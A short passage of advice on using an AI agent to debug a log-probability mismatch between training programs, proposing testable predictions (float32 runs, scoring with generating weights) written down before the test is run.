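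An engineer can ask the agent to turn its explanation into a prediction. If rounding in bfloat16 caused a gap in the log-probabilities, the gap should shrink sharply when both programs run in float32. If old weights caused it, the gap should disappear when the trainer scores each response with the weights that generated it. The agent should write down the expected result before running the test so it can't adjust the explanation afterwards.
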